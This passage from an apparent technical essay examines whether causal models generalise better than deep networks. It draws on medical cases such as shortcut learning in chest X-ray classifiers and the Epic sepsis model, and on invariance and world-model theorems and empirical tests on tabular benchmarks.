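The network trained on images from both NIH and Mount Sinai scored 0.931 on the two hospitals' pooled test images, but only 0.733 on the NIH images alone and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone. The pooled score is therefore misleading, and the drop to 0.815 in Indiana does not show that the network lost skill in an unfamiliar place.

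That figure was high because 34.2 per cent of Mount Sinai's images showed pneumonia, against 1.2 per cent of NIH's. About 91 per cent of the pooled images with pneumonia therefore came from Mount Sinai, and about 80 per cent of those without it came from NIH. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image has an AUC equal to the average of those two shares, about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for it. They also trained a network to identify the hospital from the image alone, and it was right for more than 99.9 per cent of the images from each hospital.

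To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, they built five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia affected 5 per cent of every group, and only its split between the hospitals varied. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on test images from the two hospitals. When one hospital's rate was ten times higher, the network's score rose on the pooled test but did not improve in Indiana. The network's design and training procedure were the same throughout, so the differences in performance came from the data.

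However, the network also contributed to the failure, because networks can identify the hospital from raw pixels. A statistician working from a list of clinical findings can leave the hospital out. A causal predictor uses only variables believed to cause the outcome, but someone would first have to extract those variables from the pixels, usually with another deep network.

Models that detected COVID-19 in X-rays failed similarly, losing half their predictive performance on images from new hospital systems, according to *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Models trained on a dataset from a single region, which the researchers had expected to contain fewer misleading patterns, also did well on test images from that dataset and badly on images from elsewhere.

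Treatment can also leave a visible mark on an X-ray, such as the drain doctors often insert to treat a collapsed lung. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier network whose AUC for collapsed lung was 0.940 on images with a drain and 0.770 on images without one. The network was therefore least useful for patients whom doctors had not yet treated.

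Pedersen's group examined MedCLIP, a newer model trained on both X-rays and medical reports. They attached 17 simple classifiers to successive stages of its image network to see where its confidence arose. The AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. This gap is much smaller than in the other study, but the two studies trained and tested their models differently. Confidence rose sharply only in the late stages, as it had in earlier experiments with an artificial mark planted in the images. This suggests the model may rely on drains, but a real sign of disease might also register late. The labels were also poor. Three of the five "no drain" images the group inspected contained a drain.

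Pedersen and colleagues also cite a comparison across four large X-ray collections. No network design was consistently robust, and the features of the datasets explained the failures better than the choice of design did. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) warns that adding text could strengthen a shortcut, because images and reports from one source may share the same local habits.

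Developers can repair some of these failures without giving up deep learning. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a program that adds signs of a chosen disease to a real X-ray. A network trained on a mixture of real and altered images lost most of the shortcuts that the researchers tested for. But each altered image gained signs of only one disease, and the network then tended to miss a second disease in patients who had two. On two outside datasets, networks trained on many more patients still did better. Anyone proposing a replacement would have to compare it with networks like these as well as with the network of 2018.

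### Models that pass the same test and differ in use

In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, mostly at Google, described a related problem called underspecification, in which many different models fit the training data equally well. They trained several copies of the same network that differed only in the random numbers used during training. The copies graded photographs of the eye about equally well on an ordinary test, but their performance differed much more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. A developer could not have used the ordinary test to choose the better copy.

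The group showed that a simple epidemic model has the same weakness. Early in an epidemic, the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − γ, where β is the rate at which each infected person infects others and γ is the rate at which people recover. Early case counts alone therefore cannot determine β and γ separately. For example, growth of 0.2 a day fits β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1, which would eventually infect about 94 per cent of the population, but it fits β = 0.7 and γ = 0.5 equally well, which would infect about 51 per cent.

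So a model written by experts can also be underspecified, but the problem is easier to fix. The recovery rate is a real quantity that doctors can measure by following patients. A single weight in a deep network usually doesn't correspond to anything outside the network, so developers have to test the finished network under each condition that matters.

### Language models and reworded questions

Much of the evidence in Cummings's paper concerns GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. In the studies the paper cites, GPT-4 completed about 12 per cent of planning tasks without help and diagnosed complex eye conditions with 43 to 68 per cent accuracy, far below that of trainee doctors. These figures are out of date. According to Carchidi, GPT-4 solved only about 35 per cent of the standard block-stacking puzzles, while the later o1-preview solved nearly all of them. But o1-preview scored only 37.3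 per cent on an altered and randomised version of the same test, which suggests that it relied partly on familiar wording.

Researchers can alter medical questions in similar ways. They can replace the correct option in a multiple-choice question with "none of the other answers", so that a model can no longer succeed by recognising the right phrase. A drop in accuracy may come partly from the format, since ruling out every option can be harder than spotting a correct one. Researchers can also add typing errors, extra spaces or dramatic language to a patient's message without changing its medical content. The right advice stays the same, so a model that changes its advice has made a mistake on at least one of the two versions.

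When extra spaces change a model's medical advice, the network itself is the most likely cause, because neither a bad label nor a careless hospital would explain the change. Spelling would not affect a rule-based system that asks patients to tick boxes, but that system could not read their messages. Developers have since replaced GPT-4 and o1-preview, and only tests of this kind on their successors would show how much sensitivity to wording remains.

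### The Epic sepsis model

One of the best-known failures of medical AI did not involve a deep network. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. According to Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, it was a penalised logistic regression, which has the form

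P(sepsis) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ)).

Each x is a fact about the patient and each b is a fixed weight. "Penalised" means the fitting procedure discourages large weights. The formula has no hidden layers, and statisticians used such models long before deep learning.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports a University of Michigan test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. It missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67 per cent, although it raised alerts for 18 per cent of all patients. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis. The model identified just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly, the group it could have helped most. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of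 a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs at other hospitals from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap mainly to the choice of target. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The developers had in effect trained the model to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong by its own definition. Wong and colleagues mention another likely cause, the model's use of antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor prescribes antibiotics after suspecting an infection, so the doctor may learn nothing new from an alert based on the prescription.

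Drawing a causal diagram with an arrow from suspicion to prescription might have revealed this problem, which counts in favour of causal reasoning. So does Rudin's argument about secrecy, since a hospital could not freely inspect a proprietary formula, however simple. But Epic could have dropped antibiotics as an input and changed the prediction target without changing the type of model. The hospitals share some responsibility, because health systems commonly install such tools without first testing them on their own patients.

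Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds together the predictions of many small decision trees, and each hospital can tune it on its own records. Wong and colleagues compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The old model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and the new one's from 0.82 to 0.92. With thresholds set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 per cent of the new model's alerts were correct, compared with 7 to 14 per cent for the old one. Epic had changed the method, addressed the earlier problems and added local tuning all at once, so the comparison cannot show how much the trees contributed.

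The same model can score very differently depending on the choice of target. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 198,494 hospital visits against three standard definitions of sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition. For the definition used in its training, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the researchers counted only predictions made before a clinician ordered a lactate test, an early sign that someone already suspects sepsis.

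A deep network has produced some of the more encouraging results for sepsis. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) studied COMPOSER, a network that alerts nurses in two San Diego emergency departments and labels unfamiliar cases "indeterminate" instead of making a prediction. After its introduction, 9.5 per cent of sepsis patients died in hospital, 1.9 percentage points fewer than the researchers expected without it, or about 22 lives saved in five months. However, the study was not randomised, and deaths fell significantly at only one of the two sites. The recorded death rate had been 10.3 per cent beforehand, so more than half of the estimated benefit depends on a statistical forecast that it would otherwise have risen to 11.4 per cent. No one ran COMPOSER and Epic's model on the same patients.

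### Does trust require a theory?

Worden's multiplication table shows that passing tests cannot prove a system correct in every case. Safety engineers usually need to show only that failures are rare enough. If testers draw the 120 multiplications at random from the ones people will ask for, 120 passes support the claim that the program fails in fewer than 2.5 per cent of uses, by the 3/n rule. This inference requires no theory of the table, but it holds only if future uses resemble the test. Worden's argument is therefore strongest where conditions change, where an attacker can search for inputs that cause failure, or where the permitted failure rate is too low to measure.

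Trained networks often give similar outputs for similar inputs, which is why they work on new cases at all. The network in the pneumonia study was trained without any images from Indiana, yet it reached an AUC of 0.815 there. A lookup table of its training images would have done no better than chance. But similar inputs can also produce very different outputs. Landgrebe cites experiments in which a faint pattern added to photographs made a classifier mistake a sock for an elephant. Engineers can prove that some errors of this kind won't occur, at least in small networks.

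If the argument succeeds against deep networks, it also succeeds against boosted trees, most learned world models and any causal model with thousands of fitted parameters. Worden accepts part of this consequence and wants world models to use symbolic methods or conventional software, not neural networks. But even a model with a simple formula can fail. Epic's engineers could calculate exactly how their first model would respond to any patient, and it still missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases in Michigan. They had a theory of the device but lacked an adequate theory of how its inputs related to sepsis. The calculator avoids this problem because mathematics fully defines multiplication.

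Regulators can approve a medicine without a theory of how it works. They approve drugs mainly because randomised trials show that they help patients, and psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for decades without a settled account of its mechanism. But a drug remains the same molecule after its trial, and human bodies vary less than hospitals' record systems do. Regulators also approve each drug for stated conditions and doses, and they tolerate side effects far more common than one in a billion. The comparison therefore supports using a network with fixed weights, for a stated purpose, after a trial that measured patient outcomes. It gives much less support to using a general-purpose model that its developer updates every few months.

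Worden comes close to this position. Worden accepts that a network may be worth deploying if it diagnoses better than doctors in the same circumstances, and that a self-driving taxi is safe if it drives better than people and nobody can sabotage it. Worden adds that the safety argument must then rest on the whole system, including a guardrail that can veto the network's output.

### What case reports can establish

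A well-documented failure shows that a kind of error is possible and can help engineers decide what to test next. After the studies of chest drains, for instance, anyone evaluating a model that detects collapsed lungs has a reason to report its results separately for patients without a drain.

A case report cannot show how often an error happens unless someone also counts the cases that went well. The Michigan study counted them, so its 67 per cent is a rate for that hospital. A collection of striking chatbot mistakes gives no rate, and it probably over-represents famous systems, since journalists and researchers have more reason to examine them.

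The record of a failure also cannot show that another model would have avoided the error, because that requires running the other model on the same cases. This need not be dangerous or expensive. When the four health systems switched to Epic's second model, they left the first one running in the background, where it scored the same patients without alerting anyone. A hospital could test a causal model against a deep network in the same way before either influenced treatment.

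## What the theorems prove about causal models and robustness

Such a trial covers only the conditions that arise while it runs. Advocates of causal models rely on a theorem for conditions nobody has met yet. If everything around an outcome may change but the way the outcome arises stays the same, a predictor built on the outcome's direct causes has the smallest worst-case error.

### The invariance theorem

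The causal predictor gives the average value of the outcome for given values of its direct causes. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) credits the economist Trygve Haavelmo with recognising in 1943 that this relationship still holds after interventions on the other variables.

Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, turned this stability into a guarantee. Let 𝒫 be the set of all situations in which Y responds to its direct causes as it did in training, whatever has happened to the other variables. The causal predictor f* then satisfies

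f* = argmin_f sup_{P ∈ 𝒫} E_P[(Y − f(X))²].

Here E_P[(Y − f(X))²] is the mean squared error of a predictor f in situation P. "Sup" gives the largest error f has in any situation, and "argmin" gives the predictor whose largest error is smallest, which statisticians call the minimax predictor.

Suppose Y equals a function of its direct causes plus independent random noise of variance σ². The causal predictor's error is then σ² in every situation. Another predictor may also use other variables, but 𝒫 includes a situation in which those variables are pure noise. Its error there is at least σ², so its worst-case error is at least as large as the causal predictor's.

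The result assumes that nothing acts on Y directly or alters its response to its causes. Engineers can check whether the response was the same in all their training settings, but not whether it will be the same in a setting they have never seen. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues call this a strong assumption and believe that no useful guarantee is possible without one like it. Engineers must also know the direct causes, measure them, and have data over the range of values that will occur in use. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020) prove in *A causal framework for distribution generalization* that a guarantee beyond that range requires strong assumptions about the shape of the relationship, for example that it continues as a straight line.

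A hidden variable that influences both Y and its measured causes complicates the problem because the noise is no longer independent of those causes. Christiansen and colleagues show that the causal predictor is still minimax if at least one of the possible changes cuts the hidden variable's link to X. In linear models, it is also minimax if the changes can be arbitrarily large in every direction. When the changes are milder, another predictor may have a smaller worst-case error.

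The theorem restricts a predictor's inputs but not its model type, so a deep network that receives only the direct causes of Y is a causal predictor. A developer could therefore meet this restriction without giving up deep learning, by retraining a network on those variables alone.

### When the causal predictor wins and when it loses

Let X₁ be a patient's exposure to an infection, Y the severity of the resulting disease, and X₂ a laboratory reading that rises with severity:

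Y = X₁ + e, and X₂ = Y + u,

where e and u are independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The causal predictor is X₁. It misses Y by e, so its mean squared error is 1. The best predictor from both variables is their average, (X₁ + X₂)/2, which misses Y by (e − u)/2 and has an error of 0.5. In unchanged conditions, then, the laboratory reading halves the error.

Now suppose the laboratory buys a machine that reads d units higher. The causal predictor's error stays at 1, while the other predictor's rises to 0.5 + d²/4. The causal predictor has the lower error only if d exceeds √2, or about 1.4 units.

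Suppose instead that the machine stays the same but a new strain makes the disease c units more severe at every level of exposure. This breaks the theorem's first assumption. The causal predictor's error becomes 1 + c², because none of its inputs reflect the new strain. The all-variables predictor's error becomes 0.5 + c²/4, because the laboratory reading rises with severity and raises the prediction by c/2. The causal predictor has the larger error for every value of c.

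Designers can also choose a compromise. If they know that the laboratory's shift will never exceed D, the linear predictor with the smallest worst-case error gives X₂ a weight of 1/(2 + D²) and X₁ the rest. For D = 2, the weight on X₂ is one sixth. The table compares the mean squared errors.

| Change | Causal: X₁ | All variables: (X₁ + X₂)/2 | Compromise: (5X₁ + X₂)/6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 0.72 |
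| Laboratory reads 1 unit higher | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Laboratory reads 2 units higher | 1 | 1.5 | 0.83 |
| Laboratory reads 5 units higher | 1 | 6.75 | 1.42 |
| Disease is 2 units more severe | 5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

Bühlmann describes a general method of this kind, anchor regression, in which one setting controls how large a shift the predictor guards against. As D grows in the example, the weight on X₂ falls towards zero and the compromise approaches the causal predictor. This agrees with a result for linear models, cited in *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023), that the causal predictor is the only minimax choice when every variable except Y can change without limit. A compromise is risky if its designers underestimate the possible changes. The one in the table does worse than the causal predictor once the laboratory's shift exceeds about 3.2 units.

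A buyer may care more about average performance than about the worst case. If the shift d varies from hospital to hospital with an average of zero, the all-variables predictor has the higher average error only when the variance of d is above 2. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove something similar for a model where the strength of the link from Y to X₂ varies between settings. If that strength varies around zero, the causal predictor is at least as good on average. If it varies around some other value, the causal predictor is guaranteed to do better on average only when the settings differ enough.

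The theorem supports a switch only for a buyer who can say which changes are likely and how large they will be. For example, a hospital has a reason to prefer causes as predictors if it often replaces its equipment, but a reason to keep the laboratory readings if it expects new strains.

### Diagnosis works from effects

A strict causal predictor, which uses only the direct causes of its target, is useless for many medical tasks. Pneumonia causes the shadow on a chest X-ray, so a strict causal predictor of pneumonia would have to ignore the image.

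Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, analyse a less drastic rule for cases where people change their own data in response to a predictor, such as a driver who picks a different colour of car to get a cheaper insurance quote. The rule is to predict Y from a "stable blanket" of inputs, which contains the direct causes of Y, the direct effects of Y that the expected changes cannot reach, and the other direct causes of those effects. Suppose the patient in the example has a second reading, X₃ = Y + w, from a laboratory that will not change, where w is also independent noise of variance 1. The average of X₁ and X₃ then has an error of 0.5 no matter how far the first laboratory's readings drift.

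Kühne and colleagues prove that the stable blanket never has a larger error than the direct causes alone in any situation their model allows. It is also minimax (has the smallest worst-case error) among all predictors if the possible changes are strong enough to make the excluded variables worthless. Otherwise it can exclude variables that would reduce the worst-case error. For example, a test for a disease that affects half of all patients might have a switch that makes it always right in one position and wrong 10 per cent of the time in the other. If outsiders control the switch, the stable blanket excludes both the test and the switch and predicts a 50 per cent chance for everyone, with a mean squared error of 0.25. A predictor that used the test could keep its error to at most 0.09. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) also proves that a predictor built to ignore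 an irrelevant attribute is not always minimax.

For X-rays, the rule would keep the shadow the disease produces and drop the marks a hospital adds. Someone would still have to extract the shadow from the pixels, and a new scanner can change how it looks.

### Robust systems must have learned causes

In the invariance theorem, a designer chooses the inputs, whereas Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, asked what a system must have learned if it already copes with change. They consider an agent, meaning any system that chooses actions to achieve a goal. The agent is told which variables in its surroundings have changed and how, and must make a nearly optimal decision without further training. If it can do so for every change in a large class, its decisions determine an approximate causal model of everything that influences its success, including both the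 arrows and the probabilities. When the agent's performance is close to the best possible, the model's error shrinks in proportion to the remaining shortfall.

An invented pump shows how decisions can reveal a model. An agent must decide whether to repair a pump that it cannot inspect, and a repair is worthwhile if the chance of a fault exceeds one half. An engineer tells the agent that with probability q the pump was cooled, and that otherwise the engineer broke it on purpose. Suppose the agent orders repairs until q reaches 0.625 and then stops. At that point the chance of a fault must be one half, so

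0.625p + 0.375 = 0.5,

which gives p = 0.2. The agent's decisions imply that 20 per cent of cooled pumps have faults. Repeating the exercise with heated pumps would reveal whether temperature influences faults. Richens and Everitt's proof uses switching points of this kind to reconstruct the whole model.

The theorem applies only if the agent can handle changes to every relevant variable, including variables it can't observe, and every random mixture of those changes. The best decision must also depend on the state of the surroundings. The theorem excludes tasks in which the agent's action affects its success by altering those surroundings, as an insulin pump's dose does. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such tasks, but they did not prove it.

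They also prove the reverse, that an accurate causal model is enough to work out good decisions after any such change. This is the strongest theoretical support for learning causes. However, their theorem holds regardless of the agent's architecture or training. A deep network that met its conditions would therefore already contain causal knowledge, and the lack of that knowledge is the usual reason given for replacing deep networks.

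### Competent planners contain a world model

A related theorem, from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), concerns new goals rather than a changed environment. It applies to an agent given goals of up to n steps, such as "reach the store room, then fetch the part, then return". For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The environment must have a finite number of states, all visible to the agent and reachable from one another, and its rules must not change over time.

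The theorem states that an observer can then work out, from the agent's choices alone, the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof infers probabilities from the agent's choices between goals. Suppose a door opens on 30 per cent of attempts. The observer asks the agent to commit to either "at most k openings" or "more than k", then try the door 100 times. As k increases, a competent agent switches from "more than k" to "at most k" near k = 30, which lets the observer estimate the 30 per cent.

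In this theorem, "contains" means that the agent's choices carry enough information to reconstruct the probabilities. It doesn't mean that the agent stores them in a part that engineers could inspect, or that it uses them to plan. The theorem doesn't cover agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can perform perfectly even if its choices carry no information about these probabilities. A network that only labels X-rays has no multi-step goals, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

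The error bound is weakest, relative to an event's probability, for the rare events that matter most to safety engineers. If an agent handles goals of 101 steps with δ = 0.1, the estimate for an event with a probability of one half is off by at most 0.075. The estimate for a one-in-1,000 event could be off by 0.0047, almost five times the probability itself, so the agent might treat a rare disaster as impossible and still meet the theorem's standard.

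To test the method, Richens and colleagues trained agents in a simulated world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's condition, yet the researchers still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. Two later papers relax the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their surroundings. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance only on average over a set of test goals. It also proves that even a perfect model of this kind generally isn't enough to answer the third kind of causal question, such as whether a patient who died after taking a drug would have lived without it.

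A recovered world model may also lack causal detail. If two variables change together at each step, the probabilities of the next state may not show which one influences the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

Both theorems assume a system that already performs well over a vast range of tests, and neither identifies an existing network that does. To show that a network qualifies, engineers would have to run those tests, and the amount of testing needed would rise steeply for rare failures. The pneumonia network that relied on signs of the hospital would not have qualified. A network that fails the conditions is not necessarily worse than the alternatives, because a hand-drawn causal model with a wrong arrow would also fail them.

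The 2025 result gives engineers one reason to build world models explicitly. If a capable agent has to learn a model anyway, a separate one is easier to inspect and can be used to plan for new goals. Richens and colleagues make this argument, but they also suggest extracting models from networks that lack an explicit one, in which case the networks would not have to be replaced.

### Stability barriers for neural networks

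A network is stable if small changes in its input cause only small changes in its output. In 2022 Matthew Colbrook, Vegard Antun and Anders Hansen proved that stable and accurate networks can exist for a task even though no training procedure can find them. They studied problems such as reconstructing a medical image from a limited number of scanner measurements.

Their main theorem shows that, for some well-behaved problems, no training algorithm, even one that makes random choices, can produce with probability above one half a network whose output is correct to three digits. For the same problems, some algorithm can produce a network correct to two digits, but only with an unlimited supply of training data, and one correct digit is possible with a fixed number of examples. The same pattern holds if all three digit counts are raised by the same amount.

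This undermines a common defence of deep learning, that a large enough network can approximate almost any function. The existence of a good network doesn't help an engineer who cannot compute it. But the theorem shows only that such problems exist, not that pneumonia detection or driving is among them. It also doesn't prove that a causal or physical model could supply the missing digit.

Colbrook, Antun and Hansen also described conditions under which stable networks are computable. They built some, called FIRENETs, by turning the steps of a known optimisation method into network layers, and proved them stable. FIRENETs use the known relationship between an image and the scanner's measurements, so this result supports building physical knowledge into networks rather than discarding them.

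### Why data alone cannot supply the arrows

Causal models face a barrier of their own. As with the invented hospital's records, different arrows can fit the same data, however much of it there is. Let every noise term follow the normal distribution, and compare two models:

- Model A: X has variance 1, and Y = X + e, where e has variance 1.
- Model B: Y has variance 2, and X = Y/2 + v, where v has variance 1/2.

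Both models give X and Y averages of 0, variances of 1 and 2 respectively, and a covariance of 1. These numbers completely describe two jointly normal variables, so the models fit any observational dataset equally well. But if someone sets X to 2, model A predicts that Y will average 2, while model B predicts that Y's average will stay at 0. A hidden common cause of X and Y could also produce the same data.

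Extra assumptions can determine the causal direction. Bühlmann lists several that researchers use, such as certain kinds of nonlinear relationship, noise that is not normally distributed, or known error variances. The data may not be able to confirm these assumptions.

The barrier applies to deep networks too. Richens and Everitt point out that a learner that can handle changes to either X or Y must have learned which causes which. If the training data do not determine the direction, no method can guarantee good decisions after both kinds of change unless it makes further assumptions. The advantage of a causal model is that its arrows make those assumptions explicit, so an expert can dispute them.

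Invariant causal prediction uses data from several settings to find direct causes of Y. It looks for sets of variables whose relationship with Y is the same in every setting, and keeps only the variables that belong to all of those sets. If Y's mechanism stays fixed and no hidden variable interferes, the chance of wrongly selecting any variable as a direct cause is at most 5 per cent, or whatever limit the user chooses. Because the method is this cautious, it finds few causes. Bühlmann reports an application to 6,170 yeast genes, with 160 measurements of normal yeast and 1,479 of yeast with a single gene deleted. The method selected eight causal links, and tests on held-back deletions confirmed six of them.

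Even a purpose-built machine can have unexpected causal links. Kühne and colleagues used a light tunnel, a laboratory device whose makers publish part of its causal graph. Taken at face value, the graph implied that the sensors' readings are independent of one another once the light source's setting is known. The data contradicted this, and the researchers suspect that background light affected all the sensors. A predictor based on the published graph left out two useful sensors and made larger errors than one that included them.

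## Do causal predictors hold up better in new settings?

The light tunnel is a single laboratory device. Nastl and Hardt ran a much larger test in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), using 16 prediction tasks from surveys, hospital records and school data. They asked whether predictors that use only the causes of an outcome are more accurate among people unlike those in the training data. In every task, predictors that used all the available variables did best, within the margin of error, in both the old setting and the new one.

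Deep networks and boosted trees competed on both sides, so the study compared sets of inputs, not kinds of model.

### The sixteen tasks

Fourteen of the tasks come from TableShift, a benchmark that Josh Gardner, Zoran Popovic and Ludwig Schmidt published in 2023. In each of these, the training data and the final test data come from different places or different groups of people. Nastl and Hardt sorted the variables in each task using published research, government sources and a doctor's advice. They called a variable causal if it almost certainly influences the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome influences it. The larger "arguably causal" set adds variables whose influence is plausible but uncertain, or runs in both directions. An anti-causal variable is an effect of the outcome.

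| Outcome | New setting | All variables | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Unemployment | People without a high school diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Voting | The American South | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Diabetes | Other racial groups | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| High blood pressure | Overweight and obese people | 18 | 14 | 5 |
| Death in hospital | Patients insured by Medicare | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

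The diabetes task uses an American health survey. The four causal variables are sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity, diet, exercise, alcohol and current smoking are only arguably causal, because people often change their habits after a diagnosis and insulin can cause weight gain. The six anti-causal variables are high blood pressure, high cholesterol, coronary heart disease, heart attack, stroke and current health insurance. Insurance counts as anti-causal because the cost of treatment encourages people to buy it.

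For each set of variables, Nastl and Hardt trained boosted trees, a simple neural network, five deep-network designs for tabular data and several methods meant to withstand distribution shift. They tuned each method for 50 rounds and chose the best version using only data from the old setting. They trained about 42,000 models for the main results. They also included the best results from TableShift's own experiments, which used the full tables. This gave the full set of variables slightly more chances to do well, but that is unlikely to explain such a uniform result.

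The size of the advantage varied by task. In the diabetes task, the plotted accuracies in the new setting all lie between about 82.5 and 83.5 per cent, while in the income task they range from about 60 to 80 per cent. In 7 of the 16 tasks, models limited to the causal variables did little more than predict the most common answer for everyone. The arguably causal set beat the strict set in every task, again within the margin of error.

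Using only causal predictors lowered accuracy without generally making it more stable across settings. In seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly less between settings with the full set than with the causal set. It fell less with the causal set only for deaths in hospital, because the model predicted the majority outcome for everyone. The falls for the full and arguably causal sets were indistinguishable in 15 of the 16 tasks.

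Adding anti-causal variables (effects of the outcome) to the causal ones also improved accuracy in the new setting in all five tasks that included them. Used alone, the anti-causal variables predicted no better than a constant answer in the old setting, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new one.

### Algorithms that look for stable relationships

Instead of relying on experts to sort the variables, some methods try to find stable relationships in data from several settings. The best known is invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019. It trains a network to turn the inputs into a representation φ for which one final predictor w is the best choice in every training setting:

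minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘φ) over φ and w, where w also minimises Rₑ(w∘φ) in each setting e.

Here Rₑ is the average error in setting e. In the earlier example of the laboratory that buys a new machine, a predictor based on the readings would need a different correction at each hospital. IRM should therefore learn to ignore the readings. In practice, programmers replace the strict condition with a penalty and have to tune its strength.

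Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz tested IRM and competing methods on images in DomainBed (2020), a benchmark that tunes every method the same way. No method consistently beat ordinary training on the pooled data, and Gardner's group later found similar results on tabular data. Eight of Nastl and Hardt's tasks had enough training settings to run IRM and four related methods. None of the five methods beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal variables, and their accuracy usually fell between that of ordinary models trained on each of the two causal sets.

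Causal discovery algorithms, which try to infer cause and effect from data, returned no causes for most tasks. Invariant causal prediction returned causes in one of six tasks, the PC algorithm in four of fourteen, and the FCI algorithm in one of fourteen. Some of the causes they returned were wrong. The PC algorithm identified weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, but unemployment is the reason people work fewer weeks.

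*From Training to Deployment* (Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer diagnostic for trained models. It replaces one variable's values with values from another setting and measures how much the model's output changes. If the change is the same size across settings, the method labels the variable causal. The method sorted variables perfectly in simulations that met its assumptions, one of which is that the causes have the same distribution in every setting. On real data, its best AUC for separating causal from non-causal variables was only 0.69 for bicycle rentals and 0.63 for wine quality. A developer who wants to restrict a model to causes therefore still depends mainly on expert judgement.

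Nastl and Hardt accept the invariance theorem but doubt that real tabular data meet its assumptions. They conclude that "the burden of proof is on proponents of causal techniques", who should supply real datasets on which their methods succeed. They also point out that social scientists rarely expect a causal relationship to be universal. For example, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee, but much less in California.

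### Were the tests fair to causal predictors?

One objection is that the tables left out important causes. The theorem requires all the direct causes of an outcome, and the strict diabetes set does not include obesity. The arguably causal sets partly answer this objection, since Nastl and Hardt designed them to include every recorded cause, and these sets still did no better than the full tables. The researchers also moved single variables in and out of the causal sets and tried 500 random subsets of the variables in each task. The full set stayed ahead in every task except predicting whether a pupil would answer a question correctly. In that task, accuracy at new schools rose when the researchers removed the variable for the skill the question tested, although that skill is almost certainly a cause of the result.

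No one can use these tables to test the effect of unrecorded causes. Hospital records also omit many causes, so a hospital that wanted to rely on the theorem would have the same problem.

Another objection is that the shifts were too mild. The theorem concerns the worst possible change, but the accuracy of the diabetes models fell by only four to five percentage points. Nastl and Hardt's simulations support this objection, because causal variables gave the best accuracy only after a strong shift. They also suggest why the full set did well in milder conditions. If a new region contains the same kinds of people in different proportions, and each kind has the same chance of the outcome as before, the best prediction for each person does not change. A model that uses the full set can then do well because it can distinguish more kinds of people.

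Nestor and colleagues (2019) trained models on intensive-care records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years, which included an abrupt natural shift when the hospital changed its clinical information system in 2008. Models that used the raw entries became much less accurate after the change, but models held up well if experts had first combined entries that measured the same bodily quantity. Nastl and Hardt mention this result as possible support for causal modelling. However, combining several labels for heart rate is mainly consistent record-keeping, and a deep network can use the combined variable too.

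Accuracy is also a poor measure of harm. If 13 per cent of people have diabetes, a program that predicts that no one has it is 87 per cent accurate but misses every case. Nastl and Hardt therefore repeated the analysis with balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy among people with the condition and among people without it, and the findings held. They did not weight missed cases and false alarms by how much harm each causes. Each task also had only one test set from a new setting, so the study could not measure how badly each predictor did in the worst of many hospitals, which is closer to what the theorem addresses.

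### Hidden confounding

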